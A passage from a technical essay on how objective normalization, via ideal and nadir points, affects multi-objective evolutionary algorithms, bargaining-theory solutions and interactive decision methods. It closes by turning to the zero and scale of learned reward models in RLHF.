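The 2017 experiment used penalty-based boundary intersection (PBI), not the Chebyshev function. PBI draws a ray from the ideal point for each set of weights. A solution's score is its distance along the ray plus a penalty, here five times its distance from the ray.

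PBI can return the wrong end of the front, a failure that the Chebyshev function does not share. On a straight front from (a, 0) to (0, b), a ray along the first axis should lead to (a, 0), which scores a. The opposite end, (0, b), is at distance 0 along the ray and distance b from it, so with a penalty of 5 it scores 5b. If a is more than 5b, PBI returns (0, b) instead. The early estimates on DTLZ1 differed by a factor of about 25, which is enough to cause this.

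Chebyshev scalarization would still return the point where the ray meets the front. A 25-fold error also does harm here, because with equal weights it moves the solution on a straight two-objective front from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.04, 0.96). But a ray toward one end of the front still reaches that end, so the losses measured with PBI may overstate how much diversity is lost with Chebyshev scalarization.

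In *Effect of Objective Normalization and Penalty Parameter*, Chen, Deb and colleagues (2021) also focus on PBI. They analyze how unstable normalization affects PBI-based versions of MOEA/D and NSGA-III, with tests on 3 to 15 objectives.

Direct evidence on the Chebyshev function is more limited. The 2007 MOEA/D paper tested it with normalization on two problems, one with unequal objective ranges and one with an objective multiplied by 10. Normalization spread the solutions much more evenly. But both problems had only two objectives, and the comparison relied on plots of single runs.

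The normalized Chebyshev formula is still in use. *Routing-Led Evolutionary Algorithm for Large-Scale Multi-Objective VNF Placement Problems* (2025) applies it to placing software-based network functions. The paper calls computing the ideal and nadir points in advance "difficult and unnecessary". Its formula defines the nadir point as the worst feasible values, but its implementation uses the worst values in an archive of non-dominated solutions. The two definitions can give very different scales, as design F showed.

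Differences in how normalization is implemented make experiments harder to compare. He et al. report that a small difference between two implementations of normalization in NSGA-III caused a vast difference in performance. The original code for MOEA/DD normalizes the objectives, but the paper that introduced the algorithm doesn't mention this. Other researchers often test MOEA/DD without normalization, and it then does badly on problems whose objectives have unequal ranges.

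### Searching near a target

A decision maker may want only the part of the front near a target, which is a list of desired objective values. This makes normalization harder, because a population that gathers near the target no longer covers the ends of the front, where the ideal and nadir values are found.

Tanabe (2023), in *Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, tested three ways to estimate the points:

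- **Population only:** both points come from the current population and its offspring.
- **Best so far:** the ideal point comes from a running record, and the nadir point from the current population and its offspring.
- **Archive:** the ideal point comes from the running record, and the nadir point from an archive of extreme non-dominated solutions.

Tanabe added each method to three algorithms and ran every combination 31 times on 15 problems, with two to six objectives. One of these algorithms, MOEA/D-NUMS, minimizes an augmented Chebyshev function measured from the target, so its results are the closest to direct evidence about Chebyshev scalarization.

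On the four problems whose ranges differed by factors of 10 or more, MOEA/D-NUMS did best with the archive method and second best with no normalization. The other two normalization methods, both common, did worse than none. On problems with equal or similar ranges, no normalization was usually best on one problem set. On another set, it was best early in the search but later fell behind two of the normalized versions.

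The other two algorithms, R-NSGA-II and r-NSGA-II, choose solutions partly by their normalized distance from the target. R-NSGA-II without normalization was worst on the problems with strongly unequal ranges and usually best on the others. For r-NSGA-II, using the archive was usually best on the problems with unequal ranges and four or more objectives, but with two objectives it was worse than no normalization. Tanabe concludes that no method is best in every case but that the archive is generally a suitable choice.

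All three methods estimated the ideal and nadir points much less accurately than NSGA-II, a general-purpose algorithm designed to cover the whole front. With the population-only method in R-NSGA-II, the ideal estimate got worse during the search as the population moved away from the ends of the front. The archive kept a good ideal estimate but often gave the worst nadir estimate, because it retained extreme solutions from early in the search and the algorithm rarely returned to those regions to find solutions that dominate them.

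The archive's design may add to this error. To save time, it keeps only the solution with the highest value of each objective. This gives the same estimate as an archive of all non-dominated solutions when there are two objectives, but it may not when there are three, contrary to Tanabe's statement that the estimates are the same. After a search has found A to E, the small archive holds D, C and A, which have the highest weight, cost and noise. If the dominance-resistant design G = (60, 0.05, 5) then appears, none of the three dominates it, so it enters the archive and raises the nadir estimate for weight from 9 to 60. A full archive would exclude G because it would still contain B, which dominates G.

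Tanabe also measured the objective range error, which comes from *Metric for evaluating normalization methods in multiobjective optimization* (2021). This is the standard deviation, across objectives, of

estimated range_i / true range_i.

The measure is zero when every estimate is wrong by the same factor, which fits the rule that shared errors do not change the Chebyshev choice. The population-only method was often the best by this measure, but Tanabe found little relation between the measure and the quality of the final solutions.

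One likely reason is that the measure favors methods that underestimate the ranges. Suppose one method estimates two ranges at 0.10 and 0.02 times their true lengths, and another at 3 and 5 times. The standard deviations of these multiples are 0.04 and 1, so the first method looks far better. But it distorts the relative weights by a factor of 5, and the second by only 1.67. Comparing these factors, or their logarithms, would avoid this.

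### Targets that move

Normalization can also change which part of the front counts as near the target, even when the ideal and nadir points are exact. *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (Mogami and Tanabe, 2026) gives an example with a straight front from (0.5, 0) to (0, 5) and a target of (0.4, 6). The region nearest the target is around (0, 5) when distance is measured in the original units, and around (0.15, 3.5) when it is measured after normalization.

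The ray construction gives the same answers. In normalized units, the target is (0.8, 1.2). A ray from there that changes both objectives by the same amount meets the front at (0.3, 0.7), which is (0.15, 3.5) in the original units. Without normalization, the ray misses the front and the solution is the endpoint (0, 5).

Either region can be a valid target, but the decision maker has to know which one the software will search for. Of ten earlier works that Mogami and Tanabe list, four define the region in normalized units and six in the original units. A comparison between algorithms from the two groups may therefore show only that they search for different solutions.

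Mogami and Tanabe then ran R-NSGA-II with and without normalization on two-objective problems, 31 times each, with 50,000 function evaluations per run. They scored each run by the average distance from points in the desired region to the nearest solution found, so lower is better. The distance counts only objectives on which the solution is worse than the point. The region has a radius of 0.1 in normalized units.

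| Problem | Units that define the region | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1, equal ranges, straight front | Either | 0.0052 | 0.0189 |
| DTLZ2, equal ranges, curved front | Either | 0.0085 | 0.0919 |
| DTLZ3, equal ranges, curved front | Either | 0.0127 | 0.0905 |
| DTLZ4, equal ranges, curved front | Either | 0.0598 | 0.0454 |
| SDTLZ1, second range 10 times the first | Original | 0.0016 | 0.2569 |
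| SDTLZ1 | Normalized | 0.2635 | 0.0189 |
| SDTLZ2, second range 10 times the first | Original | 0.0034 | 0.2422 |
| SDTLZ2 | Normalized | 0.1856 | 0.0964 |

As expected, each version does better on the region it searches for. But the normalized version often misses its own region. On SDTLZ2, its score of 0.0964 is about as large as the region's radius. On DTLZ2 and DTLZ3, where the ranges are equal and both versions search for the same region, normalization raised the score by a factor of 7 to 11.

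Mogami and Tanabe attribute this to poor estimates of the ideal and nadir points. As the population contracts, the scale is based on an ever smaller part of the front. This does little harm on a straight front, because every stretch has the same proportions as the whole. On a quarter-circle front like DTLZ2's, a short stretch around (0.6, 0.8) covers 4 units of the first objective for every 3 of the second, although the true ranges are equal. Around (0.28, 0.96), the ratio is about 3.4 to 1. The scores fit this explanation, since the normalized version came much closer to its region on the straight front of DTLZ1 than on the curved fronts of DTLZ2 and DTLZ3.

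Mogami and Tanabe conclude that the problem is inevitable for all algorithms that search only near a target. This seems too strong, because an algorithm can run a separate search for the ends of the front, as boundary decomposition does for the nadir point. They themselves suggest adding a search for the corners of the front.

Another option is to define the region by dominance, as the Pareto-optimal solutions that dominate the target or, if the target is unattainable, those that the target dominates. This region doesn't depend on the objectives' units. But the decision maker can't control its size, and if the target is better than the ideal point on every objective, the region is the whole Pareto front.

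### Infeasible designs

Constraints add another source of error. Early in a search, the population may contain few feasible designs or none, so an algorithm cannot always estimate the ideal and nadir points from feasible designs alone. But infeasible designs can have objective values that no feasible design reaches. He and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and Wang in which infeasible designs like these distorted the normalization and misled the search.

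Suppose the search for a machine part includes a design that is too thin to carry its load. It has a weight of −6 and a cost of −2 relative to the baseline. If the algorithm includes it in the ideal point, the weight range grows from 9 to 15 and the cost range from 6 to 8. B's score rises to 0.733 and E's to only 0.688, so E wins instead of B.

Fukumoto and Oyama (2019) studied this problem on a car-design benchmark from Mazda, and He and colleagues describe their method:

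1. Sort the feasible designs into layers by dominance, with the non-dominated ones first.
2. Place the infeasible designs after them, in order of how badly they violate the constraints.
3. Add one layer at a time and compute the ideal and nadir estimates from the designs added so far.
4. Stop when the box between the two points contains more than 5% of the population.

With a population of 100, the box must contain at least six designs. If enough designs are feasible, the infeasible ones don't affect the scale. If no design is feasible, the algorithm uses the designs closest to feasibility. The method improved the results of MOEA/D-M2M, a variant of MOEA/D, on the Mazda problem. C-TAEA, another algorithm for constrained problems, does not normalize until it has more feasible solutions than its population size.

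### A constant in the denominator

The most common remedy for very short ranges is to add a constant to each range:

normalized shortfall = (f_i(x) − ideal_i) / (nadir_i − ideal_i + ε).

With ε = 1, the value of 89.99 in the earlier example becomes 0.89. In the experiments by Ishibuchi and colleagues, raising ε from 0.000001 to 1 removed the severe harm on most problems, though not on DTLZ3 and DTLZ4. Combining ε = 1 with ranges computed from the whole population, including dominated solutions, gave the best results on many DTLZ and WFG problems. But on the problems with reversed signs, using the whole population made the results clearly worse.

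But a large constant distorts correct ranges. Ishibuchi and colleagues give the example of a straight front with ranges of 1 and 3. Adding ε = 1 to each range in the denominator makes the normalized ranges 0.5 and 0.75, so the second objective counts 1.5 times as much as it should relative to the first. With equal weights, the Chebyshev solution moves from half of each range to 60% of the first and 40% of the second.

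The constant also makes the result depend on the units again. If the machine part's weight is in pounds, B wins when ε is below 1 and E wins when ε is above 1. If the weight is in kilograms, B wins for every ε.

Later work tunes ε, which *Decomposition-Based Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm Design under Two Algorithm Frameworks* (2020) calls the normalization parameter. A method by Pang and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues, tunes it for each problem before the search, between 0.000001 and 25. Good values reduced the loss of diversity but differed between problems.

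Some algorithms also add the same constant, ε, to the numerator. This is the same as lowering the ideal estimate by ε, which makes it a utopian point. The constant prevents division by zero, but if it is small, it does not correct a range that is much too short. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.000001, the normalized value would still be 89.99.

### A floor on the range

Other algorithms change the rule only when a range looks suspicious. He and colleagues describe several versions:

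- If a range is below 10^−10, set the normalized value to 10^−10, so the objective has almost no effect on the score.
- If a range is below 10^−21, replace it with 1, so the objective keeps its original units.
- Normalize only if the longest range is less than 20 times the shortest.
- If a range is too short, include dominated solutions, as in the NSGA-III fallback.

The first two thresholds are so low that they mainly prevent numerical errors. A range of 0.01, which caused the value of 89.99, passes both. The third rule catches large differences between ranges, but it does not distinguish estimation errors from real differences in scale. On the three-objective version of SDTLZ2, the true ranges are 1, 10 and 100, so this rule would turn normalization off even with perfect estimates. The rule's developers did not test values other than 20.

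### Gradual and delayed normalization

If the estimates are worst at the start, an algorithm can rely on them less at first. He, Ishibuchi and colleagues proposed this in 2020. For an objective with estimated range R, their method divides the shortfall by

L = R / ((1 − α)(R − 1) + 1),

plus a small constant. The parameter α rises from 0 to 1 during the search. The formula is easier to read upside down:

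1/L = (1 − α) · 1 + α · (1/R).

The method multiplies each shortfall by a weighted average of 1 (no normalization) and 1/R (full normalization). In the experiments, raising α, the weight on 1/R, linearly or along an S-shaped curve during the run was more robust than normalizing fully from the start.

As α increases, the multiplier changes earlier for short ranges than for long ones. With R = 0.01, it rises from 1 to 100 and is already 10.9 at α = 0.1. With R = 100, it falls from 1 to 0.01 but is still 0.109 at α = 0.9, about 11 times its final value. An objective with a very long range therefore keeps too much influence until α is close to 1. Averaging the logarithms instead would give a multiplier of R^(−α), which treats short and long ranges alike.

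Saxena and Kapoor's version of NSGA-III subtracts the ideal values from the start, then switches abruptly to dividing by the ranges as well once a test shows that the population has stabilized. Another method runs two populations side by side, one with normalization and one without, and estimates the ideal and nadir points from the non-dominated solutions of the two combined. It improved MOEA/D on a variety of problems. The population without normalization does not depend on the nadir estimate, so it can supply solutions that the feedback loop would have excluded.

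Delay is less useful when the search can run only a few evaluations, since it may end before the estimates settle. *Component-level study of a decomposition-based multi-objective optimizer on a limited evaluation budget* (Jones, Oakley and Purshouse, 2018) emphasizes that choosing a normalization scheme is important and difficult in this setting.

### Rescaling the weights

An algorithm can also rescale the weights by the estimated ranges instead of normalizing the objectives. For PBI, the two approaches give different results, because rescaling the weights leaves distances in the original units. Li and colleagues found that, on three-objective problems with unequal ranges, MOEA/D with PBI was more robust when they rescaled the weights than when they normalized the objectives.

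For Chebyshev scalarization, normalizing the objectives and rescaling the weights are equivalent, because the formula depends only on w_i / range_i. Rescaling the weights therefore cannot correct a bad range estimate, and it can help only if the algorithm does it less often. The algorithm RVEA rescales its search directions periodically, for example every ten generations. When its developers rescaled in every generation, performance on DTLZ3 fell significantly. Less frequent updates give the population time to respond to one scale before it changes, which may weaken the feedback loop.

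### Comparisons that ignore scale

He et al. know of only two kinds of comparison that do not depend on the scale of the objectives. One compares solutions on each objective separately, as in Pareto dominance, and the other compares volumes, as in hypervolume. If we measure weight in kilograms instead of pounds, every volume shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

Algorithms that use only these comparisons need no normalization. In one test with three objectives, such an algorithm found similar solutions with and without it. NSGA-III relies partly on normalization, because it uses dominance first and normalized distances only to keep the population diverse. On the three-objective DTLZ3 problem, normalization clearly harmed MOEA/D but made little difference to NSGA-III. He et al. found no normalization method that was both effective and robust, so they encourage more work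 on algorithms that ignore scale.

Dominance does not rank Pareto-optimal solutions against each other, so a decision maker who needs one answer cannot use it in place of Chebyshev scalarization. Hypervolume can be used to choose among them, but calculating it for a large set with many objectives takes a lot of computation, and faster approximations again require normalization. Hypervolume also depends on a reference point, which algorithms usually derive from the estimated nadir point.

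For a single design, the volume is the product of its distances from the reference point on each objective. With the true nadir point (9, 6, 6) for the machine part, B has a volume of 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 and E has 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5. The other three designs have zero volume because each has the nadir value on some objective. B remains the best choice if the estimated nadir value for weight is between about 6.1 and 19.3, compared with 8.57 to 18 under the normalized Chebyshev formula.

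## Should the true nadir point set the scale when it is known?

An exact nadir point shows how far each objective varies among the Pareto-optimal solutions. Dividing each objective by that range also sets an exchange rate between the objectives, which is a value judgment that better estimation cannot confirm. The exact range is a reasonable default when nobody can say how much of one objective they would trade for another. But it makes the choice depend on solutions that nobody would pick, and a decision maker who can name acceptable levels for the objectives does not need it.

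### The case for the exact range

The exact range treats all objectives alike and does not depend on dominated designs or on the units. The analyst can also compute it without asking the decision maker anything further, which matters most when there are many objectives or no decision maker is available.

Independence from units is weaker support for the exact range than it seems, because any stated exchange rate also survives a change of units. Suppose the engineer says that one pound is as bad as one unit of cost. If the analyst switches to kilograms and converts this rate to 2.2 units of cost per kilogram, the choice stays the same. The advantage of the exact range is that nobody has to state a rate.

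Equal treatment is also a substantive assumption. For the five designs, whose nadir point is (9, 6, 6), it makes each pound of weight count as much as 0.67 units of cost. Weight may matter far more than that in an aircraft part, and far less in part of a factory floor.

### Deleting a design that nobody chooses

With equal weights, D = (9, 1, 1) has a score of 1 and ranks below both B and E. Suppose D becomes unavailable. The four remaining designs are still Pareto-optimal and the ideal point is still (0, 0, 0), but the true nadir point is now (5, 6, 6).

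| Design | Score with D available | Score without D |
|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 4, 6) | 1 | 1 |
| B = (5, 0, 3) | **0.556** | 1 |
| C = (4, 6, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| D = (9, 1, 1) | 1 | – |
| E = (3, 3.5, 3.5) | 0.583 | **0.6** |

Deleting D changes the winner from B to E, although neither of those designs has changed. The payoff table also gave (5, 6, 6) as the nadir point, but that was an error a better method could correct, whereas with D deleted it is the true nadir. The deletion raises the implied price of a pound from 0.67 to 1.2 units of cost, and nothing about how the part is used justifies the increase.

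The effect also works in reverse. A colleague who prefers B to E could add D to the list, with no intention of building it, and B would win.

With two objectives, only the two ends of the front can have this effect, because they determine both the ideal and the nadir point. With three or more objectives, a compromise like D can also have this effect.

### Solutions with absurd trade-offs

A Pareto-optimal solution can also set the scale even when it makes a trade-off that no sensible person would accept. Design H from earlier, for example, is 91 pounds heavier than D but barely quieter.

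The usual reply is to limit the admissible trade-offs, as the limit μ in boundary decomposition does, and to compute the nadir point from the solutions that remain. Wierzbicki defends such limits by arguing that decision makers usually do not mind a tiny loss on one objective if others improve considerably, so they have no interest in a solution that survives only because of a tiny advantage.

This removes H, but no reasonable limit would remove D, which is an ordinary compromise that happens to be heavy. D's trade-off rate is only 1.6, while A's is 2.25 and C's is 2. A limit strict enough to exclude D would therefore also exclude A and C, which supply the nadir values for noise and cost.

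### The same formula in bargaining theory

Bargaining theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether options that nobody chooses should matter. Their problem is closely related. For each objective, define the normalized gain over the nadir point as

g_i(x) = (nadir_i − f_i(x)) / (nadir_i − ideal_i) = 1 − s_i(x),

where s_i(x) is the normalized shortfall. A solution's smallest gain and largest shortfall add up to 1. With equal weights, minimizing the largest shortfall is therefore the same as maximizing the smallest gain. B's smallest gain is 0.444 and E's is 0.417, so B wins again. With unequal weights the two rules can differ, because the weights multiply the shortfalls and not the gains.

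In a bargaining problem, every possible agreement gives each party a payoff, and parties that fail to agree receive the payoffs of the disagreement point. Howard Raiffa proposed in 1953 that two parties should gain in proportion to the most that each could gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that this is the only solution that satisfies four axioms. On a convex front with two objectives, the normalized Chebyshev solution with equal weights is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with the nadir point as the disagreement point, because both lie where the line between the nadir and ideal points meets the front.

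The four axioms are:

- **Pareto optimality:** the parties never settle on a dominated agreement.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties receive the same payoff.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the unit or zero of a party's payoffs does not change the agreement.
- **Monotonicity:** if more agreements become possible while the ideal and disagreement points stay the same, neither party ends up worse off.

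John Nash's earlier solution maximizes the product of the gains. It satisfies the first three axioms, but instead of monotonicity it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the parties still choose the same agreement if some of the others become impossible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not satisfy this axiom.

For example, suppose two parties can reach any gains x and y with x + y ≤ 1. A new rule then caps the first party's gain at 0.5.

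| Solution | Disagreement point | Gains before the cap | Gains after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nadir point | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Nash | Nadir point | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |

After the cap, the equal split is still possible, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first party less because its best possible gain has halved. In the last two rows, the cap also moves the nadir point from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), because only the part of the front between (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) remains. Both solutions are then at the middle of that part, so even Nash's solution loses its independence when the disagreement point moves with the options.

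### Does the bargaining argument apply to objectives?

Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, summarizes the main criticism of Nash's axiom, which is that removing agreements can change the balance of bargaining power, and a rule that ignores the removed agreements cannot reflect that change. Nakamura studies a weaker axiom that requires consistency only when all parties have equal maximum payoffs both before and after the removal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this weaker axiom.

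This criticism does not justify D's influence. Deleting D does not change the best value of any objective, so no "party" loses any potential gain. B would still win after the deletion if the engineer kept (9, 6, 6) as a fixed disagreement point, so the winner changes only because the nadir point moves.

The nadir point is also an odd disagreement point. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, any party can bring about the disagreement outcome by refusing to agree. If the European Union and a candidate country were negotiating over tariffs, the disagreement outcome would be the existing tariff and no accession. In the machine part example, the analyst assembled the nadir point, with a weight of 9, a cost of 6 and a noise of 6, from three different designs, and abandoning the search does not produce a part with those values.

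Scale invariance also has a different basis in the two fields. In bargaining theory, payoffs usually express preferences over lotteries, which determine a payoff function only up to its unit and zero. The same is true of candidate rewards. But weight in pounds is a physical quantity, and an engineer may know how an extra pound affects fuel use. Nakamura notes that if a welfare function is given from outside, the criticism of independence loses its force and scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom. A known trade-off between weight and fuel use should therefore stay fixed when D disappears. The bargaining argument for normalization applies only where no such trade-off exists.

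### Three or more parties

The axioms themselves conflict once there are three parties. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, proved that no solution then satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and monotonicity together. The proof compares two problems, both with the disagreement point (0, 0, 0) and the ideal point (1, 1, 1):

1. In the smaller problem, the parties can choose (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), disagreement or any mixture of these. Every Pareto-optimal mixture gives the third party 1.
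2. In the larger problem, each party can receive up to 1 and the total can be up to 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, each party receives 2/3.
3. The larger problem contains every outcome of the smaller one, so monotonicity requires that the third party still receive at least 1. This contradicts step 2.

In the smaller problem, the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point leaves the feasible set immediately. The original Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which requires equal proportional gains, therefore gives everyone zero. Maximizing the smallest gain instead returns (0.5, 0.5, 1). But the third party drops from 1 to 2/3 when more agreements become possible, so this version violates monotonicity.

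*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) weakens the axioms to recover a unique solution for any number of parties. This solution maximizes the smallest gain, then the second smallest, and so on. The weaker axioms require monotonicity only between comparable problems and let irrelevant alternatives affect the solution only through the ideal point. D changes only the nadir point, so that exception would not cover it.

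### Finding the solution with few evaluations

Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, use this solution to pick one balanced compromise when each evaluation takes a lot of resources. They assume that all objectives are equally important and use the nadir point, the standard choice, as the disagreement point, but note that the solution depends strongly on which disagreement point is used. For fronts with gaps, they select the Pareto-optimal solution whose smallest gain across the objectives is largest.

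Their method fits a statistical model to each objective and uses it to simulate possible values for the unseen points. Each simulation has its own ideal point, nadir point and Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and the spread of these solutions measures how uncertain the answer is. The method next evaluates the point it expects to reduce this spread most. It therefore refines its estimate of the nadir point only as far as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on it.

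A simpler baseline searches in turn for each ideal value, each nadir value, and the compromise itself. To find a nadir value, it looks for a solution that is likely to be worse on that objective than any seen so far and also likely to be non-dominated.

| Test | Objectives | Initial + later evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2, a standard test problem | 4 | 10 + 60 |
| Rotated and rescaled Hartman functions | 6 | 12 + 78 |
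| Tuning a neural network that reads handwritten digits | 8 | 50 + 50 |
| Fitting a simulation of a building's occupants to real data | 9 | 100 + 100 |

Over ten runs, the main method came substantially closer than the baseline to the exact answer on the first two problems, where that answer was known. A method that maximizes hypervolume did worse than random search at finding the central compromise on DTLZ2, although it covers that front well.

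Binois and colleagues also checked whether dropping objectives would make optimization easier. On the six-objective problem, optimizing only two objectives improved those two, but the losses on the other four were larger on average.

The neural network is a real problem with a distant nadir point. Larger networks are more accurate but take longer to train, so the front extends to very slow networks and the nadir values are very high. Scaling by these long ranges makes the differences between good networks almost vanish. The search used many evaluations to locate the nadir point, and the smallest gain rose by only about 1%. The selected network was faster but slightly less accurate than the one from a rank-based version of the method.

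In the building simulation, only 55 of 400 evaluated solutions were dominated, and the nadir point was almost equal to the worst observed values, so excluding dominated solutions made little difference to the scale. Binois and colleagues also ran a version with preset limits on five of the nine errors, four at 50% and one at 30%. Each limit replaced the nadir value if the limit was stricter. The uncertainty in the smallest gain was lowest for this version and highest for the version with the estimated nadir point, which suggests that finding the nadir point was the hardest part.

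These tests measure how quickly a method finds a balanced solution under a given scale, not whether the people who need a network or a simulation would prefer that solution.

### Ranks instead of ranges

The rank-based version of Binois and colleagues replaces each objective value with the share of possible solutions that do at least as well on that objective. It then looks for the solution whose worst rank is best. The ideal point is always 0 and the disagreement point 1 on every objective, so there is no nadir point to estimate. Replacing weight with its square root or logarithm changes neither the ranks nor the winner, whereas the square root did change the winner under the range-based formula.

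The ranks depend on which solutions count as possible and how often each kind occurs. Binois and colleagues draw solutions uniformly from the design variables. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, replacing it with x² leaves the Pareto front unchanged but changes the ranks and possibly the chosen solution. They consider the method hard to bias deliberately, because this would require adding solutions near the optimum of one objective, and nobody knows where that is when the objectives are slow to evaluate.

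Ranking is easy with a short list of known designs. B ranks fourth on weight, first on cost and third on noise, and E ranks second, third and fourth, so they tie with a worst rank of 4. Suppose we add a design with weight, cost and noise values of (5.5, 5, 3.2). B dominates it, but it is quieter than E, so E drops to fifth on noise and B wins. If we instead add (4.5, 4, 4), which E dominates but which is lighter than B, B drops to fifth on weight and E wins. Adding dominated designs like these would have no effect if we scaled the objectives by their exact ranges.

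Ranks do not solve the original problem either. Deleting D from the five designs moves E up to third on noise and leaves B fourth on weight, so E wins outright.

Binois and colleagues recommend ranges when the objectives are directly comparable, and ranks when all parts of the design space have roughly comparable effects. They judge the rank-based choice clearly better for the neural network and the two choices equally good for the building simulation.

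### Levels set by the decision maker

Another tradition asks the decision maker for the scale. In Wierzbicki's method, the user names two levels for each objective: an aspiration level that would be good to reach, and a reservation level that the solution should reach if at all possible. Between these levels, a solution's achievement on objective i is

(reservation_i − f_i(x)) / (reservation_i − aspiration_i).

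The method maximizes the smallest achievement plus a small multiple of the sum of all achievements. If the aspiration levels equal the ideal point and the reservation levels equal the nadir point, achievement is the normalized gain. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) describes this framework as close to Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The two frameworks differ in who chooses the two points.

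Suppose the engineer wants a weight of 2 pounds and accepts up to 6, and wants cost and noise of 1 each and accepts up to 5. B's smallest achievement is 0.25, from its weight, and E's is 0.375, from its cost and noise, so E wins whether or not D is on the list. If the engineer accepts up to 8 pounds instead, B's smallest achievement rises to 0.5 and B wins. B overtakes E once the weight limit exceeds 6.8 pounds, so the choice between them depends on how heavy a part is acceptable, which an engineer can try to answer.

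The user can also give only aspiration levels, and Wierzbicki shows how to convert them into Chebyshev weights. Each weight is proportional to the objective's range divided by the distance from the ideal value to the aspiration level. When the Chebyshev formula divides by the range again, the range cancels:

minimize over x: the maximum over i of (f_i(x) − ideal_i) / (aspiration_i − ideal_i).

An error in the nadir point then has no effect on the maximum, and neither does deleting D.

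Wierzbicki still wants at least a rough nadir estimate, so users know what values to expect and can set sensible levels. In some versions, the ranges also affect achievement outside the two levels. But the equal-weight solution based on the ranges can serve "only as a starting point" for discussion with the user.

The method assumes that people can form meaningful levels and revise them as they learn. Wierzbicki takes this assumption from Herbert Simon's account of decision makers who develop aspirations through experience. The software accepts the levels without trying to infer the user's preferences. Users do not have to be consistent, since the method assumes their preferences will change during the process. They need to judge several objectives together, and Wierzbicki cites psychological studies that put the limit at seven to nine objectives.

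The list of options can still influence such a user. An engineer who sees that weight ranges up to 9 pounds may accept 8, but might have said 6 if the displayed maximum had been 5. D would then affect the choice through the engineer's judgment instead of the formula.

### Starting from the nadir point

The NAUTILUS family of interactive methods is based on such influences. Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues (2010), in *NAUTILUS method*, assume that past experience shapes what people hope for and that people react differently to gains and losses. Most interactive methods move from one Pareto-optimal solution to another, so every step makes at least one objective worse. NAUTILUS starts at the nadir point and improves all objectives together, reaching a Pareto-optimal solution only at the last step.

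Miettinen and Ruiz (2016), in *NAUTILUS Framework*, give the general procedure. The user chooses the number of steps and indicates where improvement matters most, for example by ranking the objectives or giving desired ratios of improvement. The method finds a Pareto-optimal target that fits. With n steps left, it moves to

((n − 1)/n) × current point + (1/n) × target.

Suppose the engineer starts at (9, 6, 6), plans four steps and has B as the first target. The first step leads to (8, 4.5, 5.25). Only B and E are at least as good as this point on every objective, so the other designs are excluded without the engineer having to reject them explicitly. The best values still within reach are 3 for weight, 0 for cost and 3 for noise. The engineer sees these limits and can continue, change direction or go back.

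Miettinen and Ruiz support this approach with three findings from psychology. People anchor on the first information they receive, even when it is irrelevant. They weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. People who have to make explicit trade-offs also feel more conflicted about the decision, which may put them off using methods that require them. A person who starts at a Pareto-optimal solution may therefore stop searching too early.

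Miettinen and Ruiz allow the search to start from an approximation of the nadir point, or from any point that the user considers clearly bad. For problems that take a lot of computation, Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues (2015) developed a variant called *E-NAUTILUS*. At each step, the user compares several points, all based on solutions computed beforehand.

The user's preferences guide the search, so the nadir point no longer fixes the exchange rate. But if people anchor as strongly as the method assumes, a bad starting point will anchor them too. B's 5 pounds look like a large improvement when the search starts from 9 pounds, but B offers no improvement on weight if D is unavailable and the search starts from 5.

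## How do worst-case methods for learned rewards set a zero and a scale?

Most worst-case methods for learned rewards choose a zero for each candidate reward, or keep the one that training produced, and do not change the scale. The methods that also divide by a range come from reinforcement learning with several known rewards. They use the best and worst returns seen so far, or a fixed lower limit, in place of the ideal and nadir points.

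### What human comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to a prompt. To train one, developers show people two responses and record which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer y_2 to y_1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))),

where x is the prompt and r(x, y) is the score of response y. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. The free constant can even differ between prompts. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, r(x, y) + C(x) fits the data exactly as well as r(x, y) for any function C.

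The unit is less arbitrary, but it measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring response. If people prefer one response 75% of the time, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they always prefer it, a larger difference always fits better, so the learned difference depends on when training stops. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) add in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the usual labels record a 51% preference and a 99% preference in the same way, which removes evidence about the size of the difference.

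Averaging several reward models avoids the problem of setting a zero, for the same reason that a weighted sum of objectives does. The minimum does depend on each model's zero, because a model whose scores all rise by 10 may never again be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call a minimum or median over such models meaningless until the models share a convention for C(x).

### The formula for rewards that are maximized

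Rewards are better when higher, so best_i is now the highest value that any policy reaches under candidate i, and nadir_i is the lowest value among Pareto-optimal policies. The normalized shortfall becomes

(best_i − value_i) / (best_i − nadir_i),

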